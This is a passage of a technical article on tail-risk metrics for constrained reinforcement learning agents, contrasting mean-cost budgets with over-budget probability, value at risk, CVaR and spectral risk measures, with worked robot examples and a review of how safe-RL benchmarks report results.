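# Tail-risk metrics for evaluating constrained reinforcement learning agents

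## Constrained agents and the averages used to judge them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the environment issues whenever the agent breaks a safety rule, and a budget for how much cost the agent may accumulate. Researchers mostly judge constrained agents by average cost, but an agent can keep its average within budget while a minority of its runs go far over. Tail-risk metrics are statistics that describe the runs with the highest cost.

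A common example is a small simulated robot on a flat floor, with one motor that turns it and another that drives it forwards or backwards. The floor has a goal circle and, around it, hazards, which are circles that the robot can cross but should not. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Each time step that the robot spends in a hazard adds a cost of 1. The run ends after 1,000 steps, and the next one starts with a new random layout.

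An episode is one complete run, from reset to end. The policy is the trained rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that maps sensor readings to a probability distribution over actions. An episode's return is its total reward. The episode cost, C, is its total cost, and d is the budget. For the robot, C is the number of steps it spends in hazards, from 0 to 1,000.

The robot comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper that introduced it, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues for keeping reward and cost separate, because a budget on cost states the safety requirement directly. A designer who merges the two has to choose how much reward to subtract for each violation, without knowing before training how safe the agent will be. A penalty that is too small yields an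 unsafe agent, and one that is too large can keep the agent from learning anything.

### A budget for expected cost

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and the budget. The task is to find the policy π that solves

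$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le d,\qquad R=\sum_t r_t,\quad C=\sum_t c_t,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step t. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Episodes differ because the starting layout, the policy's own choices and the environment's response can all involve chance.

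*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats a limit on expected total cost as the default constraint, because it is the most common form and has the best-developed theory. The survey also lists a cap on cost at every step, a limit on the probability of failure, and limits on risk measures such as conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

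A limit on the expected total does not constrain the spread of C. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate this with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10. This is well below a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

The constraint would tolerate much worse. Those ten episodes could cost 250 each before the mean reached 25. Or the robot could sit in a hazard for all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty and stay clean in the rest, which again gives a mean of 25. Small overruns can be nearly universal: if 96 episodes in 100 cost 26 and the other four cost nothing, the mean is 24.96. Because cost is never negative, Markov's inequality supplies a limit,

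$$P(C>d)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]}{d},$$

and nothing tighter follows from the mean alone. A mean of 10 against a budget of 25 caps the chance of an over-budget episode at 40%. A mean equal to the budget puts no cap on it at all.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its constraint applies to expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee a cost of at most d in every episode. The paper's safety theorem bounds this expected cost "with high probability", where the probability is over the randomness of learning and of model sampling. A reader could easily mistake the phrase for a guarantee about individual episodes.

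### Lagrangian training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls Lagrangian relaxation the most practical way to train a constrained policy. The method charges the agent for cost. Let λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, be the price of one unit. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-d),$$

and training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

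$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-d)\},$$

with η a small step size. When mean cost is above budget the price goes up, and the next policy loses more by crossing hazards. When mean cost is below budget the price comes down. The Lagrangian baselines in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a new benchmark for power-grid control, still use this update.

The update depends on the agent's costs only through their mean. One policy might incur a cost of 30 in every episode, while another incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and 300 in the tenth. Both have a mean cost of 30, which exceeds a budget of 25 by 5, so the update raises λ by 5η for each. For the 90-and-10 policy, the bracket is 10 − 25 = −15, so the update reduces the penalty for violations.

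Updating the policy, the other half of training, does not make up for this. Kushwaha and colleagues show that, for a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. Each step in a hazard therefore reduces the reward by λ, whether it is the first violation of the episode or the two-hundredth.

In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the mean from episodes it has seen, and if the sample is small, a bad episode raises the estimate for a while. The agent in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sample of one. During deployment, it adjusts λ after every episode using that episode's cost minus the budget. If the costs followed the 90-and-10 pattern, then, leaving the step size aside, a costly episode would raise λ by 75 and a clean one would lower it by 25, so three clean episodes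 would cancel the rise. Because there are on average nine clean episodes for every costly one, λ would spend most of its time at zero.

Refinements of the update have mostly aimed to make training more stable. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed that the ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and that such controllers overshoot and oscillate. They added one term proportional to the current violation and another that depends on how fast it is changing. These terms damp swings in mean cost during training, but like the ordinary multiplier they are computed from expected cost minus d, so they don't reflect how cost varies between episodes of a single policy.

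### How researchers test a finished policy

A training run trains an algorithm once from one random seed and yields one policy. To test that policy, researchers stop learning and run it on episodes not used in training. Tetteh and Fleming use 100 episodes for each run. Every reset draws a new layout, and the agent takes the mean of its action distribution instead of sampling from it, which removes one source of randomness. They add up reward and cost until the episode terminates or reaches its time limit, compute the statistics for each policy separately, and then average them over training runs.

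These totals are undiscounted, so a violation at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1. Training usually uses discounted sums, in which a cost t steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.37, and one 500 steps ahead about 0.007. A robot that violated the rule at all 1,000 steps would have an episode cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost, measured from the first step, of just under 100. Discounting makes long-range estimates easier to learn, but the budget applies to whole episodes, so the test has to use undiscounted totals.

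Papers do not always distinguish discounted from undiscounted cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs robot tasks on graphics processors for speed, defines its constraint on discounted cost but estimates it by averaging undiscounted cost over 128 test episodes. This estimate is conservative, since an undiscounted sum of non-negative costs is never smaller than the discounted one. However, a budget of 25 in the formula is a different requirement from a budget of 25 in the results table.

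### What the benchmarks ask researchers to report

Ray and colleagues recommended three numbers: average return, average episode cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They set the cost budget d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 corresponds to meeting the budget on average throughout training. Their paper mentions constraints on the probability of a large cost and on conditional value at risk as possible extensions of the framework, but its evaluation protocol uses neither.

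"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that its use of the cost rate may be controversial. It defends the measure on the grounds that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that equal sums of cost typically carry equal amounts of risk. That is a fair description of harms that simply add up, such as wear on a joint, and the mean is the right target for those. The paper also concedes that a training run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. The same objection applies to the episodes of a single finished policy, which the paper does not discuss.

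Their rule for ranking agents relies heavily on the mean. It ranks every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, and uses return and cost rate only to compare agents that satisfy it. The 90-and-10 agent therefore ranks above one that incurs a cost of 26 in every episode, however much reward the second agent earns.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, rebuilt the tasks, added robots and hazards, and supplied a library of 16 algorithms, but kept the same style of reporting. Its results tables give two figures for each algorithm and task, average reward and average cost as a multiple of the limit of 25, from ten evaluation iterations. Results within the cost limit are printed in black and those over it in grey. On PointGoal1, the task of the robot described above, TRPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 0.91, printed in black.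 That could mean a cost of about 23 in every episode, or about 230 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. One chart sorts costs into bands, up to "strongly unsafe", but it covers training and is meant to compare how much the algorithms oscillate while they learn.

Reporting had changed little by late 2026. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost is below 25, and they list as a limitation that they judge safety only by expected cumulative cost. PPO-Lagrangian, another Lagrangian method, scores 96 in the "Safe%" column of their summary table. This is the percentage of environments in which its average cost met the budget, though it is easy to misread as a percentage of episodes. CRAX also has a score for violations during training, but it measures how far the evaluated cost curve rises above d, so an agent that followed the 90-and-10 pattern from start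 to finish would get zero, the best possible score.

Agents that learn from recorded data instead of live trials are also judged by averages. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains its agent with information about which individual states are safe, but evaluates it with the standard protocol for such agents, which counts a policy as safe if its cost, averaged over 20 test episodes per training run, is within the limit. The paper notes that this measures average cost and not safety state by state. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise report meeting mean-cost budgets in all six settings on HASARD, a benchmark of first-person game tasks.

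Tetteh and Fleming describe mean-only reporting as the standard, but some papers report more. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero and reports a probability of safety alongside the reward. *BCPPO* (2026) replaces the usual costs of Safety-Gymnasium with a signal that produces occasional spikes, so that an agent can meet a mean budget and still have a bad tail. It reports the share of test episodes within budget and the mean cost of the worst 5%, as well as the average. Both papers propose methods aimed at more than the mean, which is a reason to report more than the mean. Papers whose methods constrain the mean have less reason to do so.

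### Four measures of violation

Four statistics circulate under similar names. For N test episodes with costs $C_1,\dots,C_N$, they are:

- Mean cost: the average of the $C_i$.
- Violation rate: the number of violations divided by the number of time steps.
- Share of episodes with any violation: the fraction of episodes in which $C_i>0$.
- Over-budget probability: the probability that an episode costs more than d, which researchers estimate by the fraction of test episodes in which $C_i>d$.

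When every violation costs 1 and every episode has the same length T, mean cost is T times the violation rate, so the two metrics carry the same information. They can rank agents differently when episodes can end early. Suppose one walking robot always falls after 100 steps, with 20 violations, and another always walks the full 1,000 steps, with 50. The first robot has a lower mean cost (20 against 50) and complies with a budget of 25, but its violation rate is higher (0.2 per step against 0.05).

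When episodes are equally long, the sharper conflict is between the mean and the over-budget probability. One example compares the 90-and-10 robot with a steady robot that spends exactly 20 steps in hazards every episode. Episodes again have 1,000 steps and a budget of 25.

| Measure | 90-and-10 robot | Steady robot | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 20 | 90-and-10 |
| Violation rate per step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 90-and-10 |
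| Share of episodes with any violation | 10% | 100% | 90-and-10 |
| Over-budget probability | 10% | 0% | Steady |

Both robots satisfy the mean-cost constraint. Three of the four measures favour the 90-and-10 robot, but only the steady robot stays within the budget in every episode. Which robot is safer depends on what the budget represents. If any contact with a hazard is a failure, the third row matters, and the steady robot fails every time. If 25 is a limit on each episode, the last row matters. When the budget is zero, the last two measures are the same.

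Papers use the names inconsistently, so readers have to check which measure each paper means. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) calculates its "violation rate" from a yes-or-no indicator for each of 100 test episodes, so the rate is a share of episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also uses the name for a share of episodes, but counts episodes during training, when the policy is still changing. It also reports a "violation magnitude", the average amount by which the violating episodes exceed d.

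That second number reflects how far the bad episodes go over budget, which the over-budget probability does not. If the 90-and-10 robot's ten bad episodes each have a cost of 26, its over-budget probability is 10% and its mean cost is 2.6. If they each have a cost of 240, the over-budget probability is still 10% and the mean cost is 24, which is still within budget.

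## Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The over-budget probability measures how often episodes exceed the budget, but not by how much. Banks have the same problem with losses, and the two statistics they use for it apply equally well to episode costs. Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost among the worst episodes, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of those episodes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe both statistics in the same way for portfolio losses, and thought it strange that risk managers mostly asked for VaR.

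Both statistics depend on α, the fraction of episodes counted as the worst. With α = 0.1, they describe the tenth of a policy's episodes with the highest cost.

### Exact definitions

VaR_α is the lowest cost level that at most a share α of episodes exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=\min\{c:\ P(C>c)\le\alpha\}.$$

When C is continuous, exactly a fraction α of episodes exceed VaR_α, and CVaR_α is their mean cost. But episode costs are usually whole numbers, such as steps spent in hazards, so many episodes tie. The worst tenth then has to include only some of the episodes tied at the cutoff cost.

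Suppose 4% of a robot's episodes cost 200, 10% cost 60 and the other 86% cost nothing. Only 4% of episodes exceed 60, while 14% exceed zero, so VaR_0.1 is 60. The worst tenth consists of all the episodes that cost 200 and enough of those that cost 60 to make up the remaining 6%. Its mean is (0.04 × 200 + 0.06 × 60) / 0.1 = 116. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this splitting an atom, an atom being a single value with positive probability. In general, writing v for VaR_α,

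$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}\big]+v\,\big(\alpha-P(C>v)\big)\Big),$$

where **1**{C > v} equals 1 for episodes that cost more than v and 0 for the rest. The first term covers the episodes beyond v. The second adds as many episodes at v itself as it takes to fill the share α. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, had already given an equivalent formula under the name expected shortfall, which is another term for CVaR.

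Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR is never less than the average cost of episodes that cost at least v, and never more than the average cost of episodes that cost more than v. In the example, the first average is (0.04 × 200 + 0.10 × 60) / 0.14 = 100, which underestimates CVaR because it includes 14% of episodes. The second is 200, which overestimates it.

The shortcut fails badly for an agent that is usually clean. If 5% of episodes cost 200 and the rest cost nothing, VaR_0.1 is zero. Every episode costs at least zero, so the shortcut returns the mean of all episodes, 10, when CVaR_0.1 is 100. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the shortcut as their definition of CVaR, although their algorithm calculates it from an integral over quantiles, which handles ties correctly. With α as the share of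 worst episodes, the integral is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_u\,du,$$

the average of VaR over all shares up to α.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, use this form to show that CVaR_α changes continuously with α. They prove with a different argument that it never rises as α grows. VaR_α never rises either, but it can jump. The 90-and-10 robot, which has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, has a VaR of 100 for every α below 0.1 and zero from 0.1 upwards. Its CVaR falls only from 100 at α = 0.1 to about 91 at α = 0.11.

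### Two meanings of α

Many papers use α for the confidence level, which is one minus the tail share. Rockafellar and Uryasev follow this convention, typically with α at 0.95 or 0.99, so their formulas contain the factor 1/(1 − α). Acerbi and Tasche instead use α for the tail share, which makes the factor 1/α. A "CVaR at 95%" in the first notation is CVaR_0.05 in the second.

Some reinforcement learning papers use α for both the confidence level and the fraction of outcomes in the tail. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) define CVaR at confidence level α, with the factor 1/(1 − α), but then describe it as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses. When they turn from CVaR to a limit on the probability of a high cost, they also use α for the cost limit, which was previously β, and β for the permitted probability.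 McCarthy and colleagues describe CVaR as the expected value of the worst α-fraction of costs, but a few lines later they integrate from α to 1, which treats α as the confidence level.

Whether α is the tail share or the confidence level can decide whether an agent passes. With α = 0.1 as the tail share, the 90-and-10 robot has a CVaR of 100, four times the budget of 25. With α = 0.1 as a confidence level, the average covers the worst 90% of episodes and comes to 10 / 0.9 ≈ 11, well within budget. A value such as 0.95 is almost certainly a confidence level. For a value such as 0.1, the reader has to check the formula, or better the code, to see which value of α gives the ordinary mean. If it is 0, α is a confidence level, and if it is 1, α is the tail share, as it is from here on.

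### CVaR as the solution of a minimisation

The formula that made CVaR practical comes from an earlier paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. In their 2002 paper they proved that it also holds when costs tie:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here η is a trial threshold, and (C − η)⁺ is the amount by which an episode's cost C exceeds η, or zero if it does not.

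The best threshold is VaR_α because of how the two terms change as η rises. Raising η by a small amount ε increases the first term by ε. Each episode that costs more than η then exceeds the threshold by ε less, so the second term shrinks by ε · P(C > η)/α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share α of episodes exceed η. It stops falling at the lowest η that at most a share α of episodes exceed, which is the definition of VaR_α. Since E[(C − v)⁺] = E[C · **1**{C > v}] − v · P(C > v), substituting η = v into the formula gives the exact definition of CVaR_α.

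For the robot with costs of 200, 60 and zero, η = 0 gives 14 / 0.1 = 140, η = 60 gives 60 + 5.6 / 0.1 = 116, and η = 200 gives 200. The minimum is at η = 60, which is VaR_0.1. Sometimes several thresholds give the same minimum. For the 90-and-10 robot with α = 0.1, every threshold from 0 to 100 gives exactly 100, and VaR_0.1 is the lowest of these thresholds. Rockafellar and Uryasev explain that CVaR behaves better than VaR because the minimum value of a function responds smoothly to small changes, while the point where the minimum lies can jump.

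Flat stretches also affect estimation. The natural estimate of CVaR_α from N test episodes is the mean of the αN costliest, so for 100 episodes and α = 0.1 it is the mean of the ten costliest. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this average converges to CVaR_α as N grows, with or without ties. The matching estimate of VaR_α is the lowest cost in that group, and it may not converge. For the 90-and-10 robot, it keeps switching between 0 and 100 however many episodes researchers run. It is 0 when the sample contains fewer bad episodes than expected and 100 otherwise.

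If αN is not a whole number, Acerbi and Tasche round it down. Applying the exact definition to the sample instead gives the last episode in the tail a fractional weight. With 25 episodes and α = 0.1, for example, the two highest-cost episodes count in full, the third counts half, and the divisor is 2.5. With 20 episodes, the estimate of CVaR_0.05 is the cost of the worst episode alone, so it is very noisy.

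### How the measures limit one another

Most of what one measure implies about another follows from the minimisation formula in a line or two.

CVaR_α is never below VaR_α, because at the best threshold the formula equals VaR_α plus something that cannot be negative. If CVaR_α ≤ d, then VaR_α ≤ d as well, and by the definition of VaR at most a share α of episodes cost more than d:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le d\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\le d\ \Rightarrow\ P(C>d)\le\alpha.$$

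The converse of the first implication is false, since the 90-and-10 robot has a VaR_0.1 of zero but a CVaR_0.1 of 100. The converse of the second is true when VaR is defined as the lowest level that at most a share α of episodes exceed. If at most that share exceed d, then d is one of those levels, so VaR is at most d. This is why engineers call a limit on VaR a chance constraint. Some authors instead define VaR as the upper end of the flat stretch, and then the converse of the second can fail too. The 90-and-10 robot goes over budget in exactly 10% of episodes, but its upper VaR_0.1 is 100, which is above the budget.

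CVaR_α also lies between the mean and the maximum cost. C never exceeds η + (C − η)⁺, and dividing the last term by α cannot shrink it, so the expression in the formula is at least the mean for every η. A limit on CVaR is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on the mean. Setting η to the highest possible cost makes the second term zero, so the minimum over η is at most that cost.

A policy is tail-safe if its CVaR_0.1 is no greater than the budget. Such a policy meets the usual constraint on mean cost and goes over budget in fewer than one episode in ten, though that can still be fairly often. For example, with a budget of 25, a policy is tail-safe if 9% of its episodes cost 27 and the others cost nothing, because its CVaR_0.1 is 24.3.

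Because violation costs are never negative, there is also an upper limit that depends on the mean alone. Setting η = 0 gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

The limit holds with equality exactly when at most a share α of episodes have any cost. The fraction of all cost that falls in the worst share α of episodes is α · CVaR_α / E[C]. If CVaR_0.1 is near ten times the mean, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for nearly all the cost, and if it is five times the mean, the worst tenth accounts for half. If it equals the mean, every episode costs the same. This fraction measures how concentrated the violations are, not how serious they are. A policy with a mean of 0.1 and a CVaR_0.1 of 1 reaches the maximum fraction of 1 with very little cost.

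Given the bound, a mean of 2.5 or less is enough to guarantee that a policy is tail-safe with a budget of 25. A policy with a mean of exactly 25, which the standard constraint allows, can have a CVaR_0.1 anywhere from 25 to 250.

### Five policies and the choice of α

The table applies the measures to five simple policies with a budget of 25. Every policy except the steady one has zero cost outside the episodes listed.

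| Policy | Mean | Over-budget probability | VaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every episode | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 in 5% of episodes | 10 | 5% | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 30 in 5% of episodes | 1.5 | 5% | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 900 in 5% of episodes | 45 | 5% | 0 | 450 | 900 |
| 1,000 in 0.1% of episodes | 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The policy with occasional episodes of cost 200 has a lower mean cost than the steady policy (10 against 20) but a much higher CVaR_0.1 (100 against 20). The mean gives the right ranking when harm adds up across episodes, as wear does, while CVaR gives the right ranking if a single episode of 200 does damage that 19 zero-cost episodes cannot offset. VaR_0.1 agrees with the mean here because the bad episodes make up only 5% of the total and so lie entirely beyond the level it measures.

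The policies with costs of 30 and 900 have the same over-budget probability and the same VaR_0.1, although one barely exceeds the budget and the other spends most of its bad episodes inside hazards. Their CVaR_0.1 values differ by a factor of 30, as do their mean costs, and the worse policy's mean of 45 violates even the ordinary constraint on mean cost. The over-budget probability is enough when every failure is about equally bad. Chow and colleagues similarly consider VaR most useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle.

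The last row shows the limits of CVaR itself. Once in 1,000 episodes the robot spends the entire episode in a hazard, yet its CVaR_0.1 is only 10, so it counts as tail-safe. CVaR_0.1 is this low because it averages over the worst tenth of episodes, which contains 99 cost-free episodes for every disaster. For this policy CVaR_α is 1/α, so it stays within the budget for every α of 0.04 or more and reaches 1,000 only at α = 0.001. Whenever costly episodes are rarer than α and all other episodes are cost-free, CVaR_α is the mean divided by α and adds no information to it.

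α should be no larger than the frequency of the failures that matter, and which failures matter depends on how much the robot will be used. If a disaster occurs about once in 1,000 episodes, a robot that runs 10,000 episodes will have about ten, while one that runs 20 will probably have none. A small α requires a longer test, since at α = 0.001 only one episode from a test of 1,000 contributes to the average.

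Papers that report different values of α are partly comparable. The product α · CVaR_α is the cost per episode that the worst share α contributes, and for non-negative costs it can only grow as the share grows. It follows that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}\le\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}\le 2\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}.$$

*BCPPO* reports the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes, so its test is stricter than CVaR_0.1 by a factor of at most two. VaR has no similar bound. When α falls from 0.1 to 0.04, the VaR of the second policy in the table rises from 0 to 200.

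### Coherence

Writers who prefer CVaR to VaR often give as their reason that CVaR is coherent. The term comes from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have. Stated for costs, with ρ for the measure, they are:

- Monotonicity: if C₁ never exceeds C₂, then ρ(C₁) ≤ ρ(C₂).
- Translation: adding a fixed cost a to every outcome adds a to ρ.
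- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies ρ by the same number.
- Subadditivity: ρ(C₁ + C₂) ≤ ρ(C₁) + ρ(C₂).

VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each of which costs 100 with probability 4% and otherwise nothing, and take α = 0.05. Each hazard alone has a VaR of zero, because it causes a cost in fewer than 5% of episodes. At least one of them causes a cost in 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% of episodes, so the VaR of the total is 100. The CVaR of each hazard is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the total, both hazards strike in 0.16% of episodes, and episodes that cost 100 fill the remaining 4.84% of the tail:

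$$\frac{0.0016\times 200+0.0484\times 100}{0.05}=103.2,$$

which is less than 80 + 80 = 160.

Acerbi and Tasche built a similar example from two risky bonds that cannot both default to show that averaging all outcomes at or beyond VaR is not subadditive either. With the two hazards, this shortcut gives 4 for each and 102 for the total. When costs are discrete, CVaR is therefore coherent only if ties are treated correctly.

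We can see why CVaR is subadditive from a sample of 100 episodes with two hazards. Over the ten episodes with the highest total cost, the first hazard contributes no more than it does over its own ten worst episodes, and the same is true of the second hazard. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by ten shows that the CVaR of the total cost is at most the sum of the two hazards' CVaRs.

Acerbi and Tasche consider subadditivity part of the meaning of risk, and they do not call a measure without it a risk measure. Their practical argument is that if each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, a regulator wants to be sure that the bank as a whole holds enough. VaR does not guarantee this, because the bank's risk as measured by VaR can be far greater than the sum of the branches' risks. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, disputes subadditivity even for banks,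 because a merger can create risks that did not exist while the banks were separate.

CVaR is preferable for testing a robot mainly because it depends on the size of the overruns. Its subadditivity hardly matters, because a test produces one total cost per episode and involves no mergers or diversification.

Subadditivity is useful when designers split a cost budget between hazards, such as collisions and speeding, and check each separately. If the CVaR_α of each part stays within its share, the CVaR_α of the total is guaranteed to stay within the whole budget. Separate VaR checks don't guarantee this for VaR. In the example, both hazards pass with a budget of zero, yet 7.84% of episodes exceed it. Designers who prefer to limit probabilities can still add them, since two parts that each exceed their share in at most 4% of episodes exceed the whole budget in at most 8%. Rau-Bredow's objection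 has a counterpart here, because two violations together can do more harm than the sum of each alone. In that case, adding their costs understates the harm, and no statistic of the total can correct the error.

The case for requiring monotonicity is stronger than the case for requiring subadditivity. McCarthy and colleagues criticise an earlier method for constraining a combination of mean and standard deviation, because the combination is not a coherent risk measure. If the score is the mean plus two standard deviations, for example, a robot that spends 100 steps in hazards in every episode scores 100. A robot that spends 100 steps in hazards in half of its episodes and none in the rest has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so it gets a worse score of 150, although it never does worse than the first robot. A safety measure that penalises clean episodes is hard to defend under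 any reading of the budget, and CVaR, which is monotonic, never does this.

Coherence also helps investors minimise CVaR, but this benefit carries over poorly to reinforcement learning. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity make CVaR convex, so when losses depend linearly on how much an investor puts into each asset, any local minimum of CVaR is also a global minimum. A robot's costs do not depend linearly on the weights of its neural network, so optimising a neural policy under a CVaR constraint remains hard.

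### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives every episode in the worst share α the same weight and ignores the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the weight rise gradually with cost. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, a 2024 paper, define it as

$$\rho_\sigma(C)=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at position u when all episodes stand in order from cheapest to costliest. The weight function σ, called the spectrum, is non-negative, never decreases and has a total of 1. A constant spectrum gives the mean. A spectrum of zero up to 1 − α and 1/α above it gives CVaR_α.

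Kim and colleagues also use a power spectrum, which is σ(u) = 10u⁹ at a confidence level of 0.9. Its value equals the expected cost of the worst episode in a batch of ten independent ones. A policy with a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and a policy with a cost of 1,000 in 1% both have a mean of 10 and a CVaR_0.1 of 100, but the power spectrum gives about 65 for the first and 96 for the second. Most spectra have no such simple interpretation, whereas CVaR_0.1 is easy to understand as the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which is a considerable advantage in a results table.

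### From finance to reinforcement learning

Researchers began applying percentile criteria to Markov decision processes in the 1990s and CVaR in the mid-2000s. Chow and colleagues, who review this history, note that the early work looked for exact solutions and could handle only relatively small problems. Learning algorithms that used CVaR followed from about 2010, but few treated it as a constraint. Their paper, submitted in 2015, addresses this by formulating two problems, one that limits the CVaR of cumulative cost and one that limits the probability of a high cost.

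For CVaR they used the minimisation formula and made η a quantity that the algorithm learns along with the policy. In the notation of the ordinary Lagrangian method, the policy, η and the multiplier λ enter the expression

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]-d\Big).$$

When η reaches its best value, the bracket equals CVaR_α − d. For the 90-and-10 robot with α = 0.1 and a budget of d = 25, this is 100 − 25 = 75, so λ rises. The ordinary update, which uses the mean, would lower λ.

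The penalty for a single violation is also no longer constant throughout an episode. It is zero until the episode's cost passes η, and then each further step in a hazard adds a penalty of λ/α, or ten times λ when α is 0.1. The best action can therefore depend on how much cost the episode has already accumulated, so Chow and colleagues add a running total of the cost to what the policy observes. Earlier theoretical work by Ott and by Bäuerle had shown that an optimal policy needs no history beyond the time, the current state and this running total.

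They proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, and tested them on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing which advertisements to show. Their CVaR constraint uses discounted cost because, they explain, it is natural in finance and marketing to put more weight on the present. Their probability constraint uses undiscounted cost because, they argue, a future threat in engineering often matters as much as a current one. The engineering argument applies to a budget for a whole episode, whether the budget limits the mean cost or its CVaR.

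## What the single worst episode shows

The robot that spends one episode in 1,000 entirely inside a hazard, and otherwise incurs no cost, counts as tail-safe. Its worst episode, with a cost of 1,000, describes the danger better than CVaR_0.1 does, provided the test happens to include such an episode. But "worst case" can mean three different things:

- The observed maximum is the highest cost among the N episodes of a test.
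- The highest possible cost is the lowest level that the policy has zero probability of exceeding. For this robot it is 1,000.
- The adversarial worst case is the highest cost that an opponent can cause by choosing the conditions of the episode.

The observed maximum never exceeds the highest possible cost and usually falls short of it. The adversarial worst case depends on what the opponent may change. If the opponent can only pick starting layouts that the environment could have drawn, the adversarial worst case cannot exceed the highest possible cost. In *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker distorts what the agent observes at every step, within a fixed distance of the truth, and the worst case is the highest cumulative cost that such distortions can cause. It can exceed any cost the policy would incur with accurate sensors, so it measures robustness to faulty or hostile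 sensors and gives little information about the tail in normal operation.

### The observed maximum depends on the number of episodes

Adding episodes to a test can raise the maximum but never lower it. Suppose episode costs follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that low costs are common and high ones increasingly rare. The lowest of N such costs averages m/N. An exponential cost that has passed any level has on average another m to go, so the other N − 1 costs start afresh from there, and the gap to the next one averages m/(N − 1). Adding up all the gaps gives

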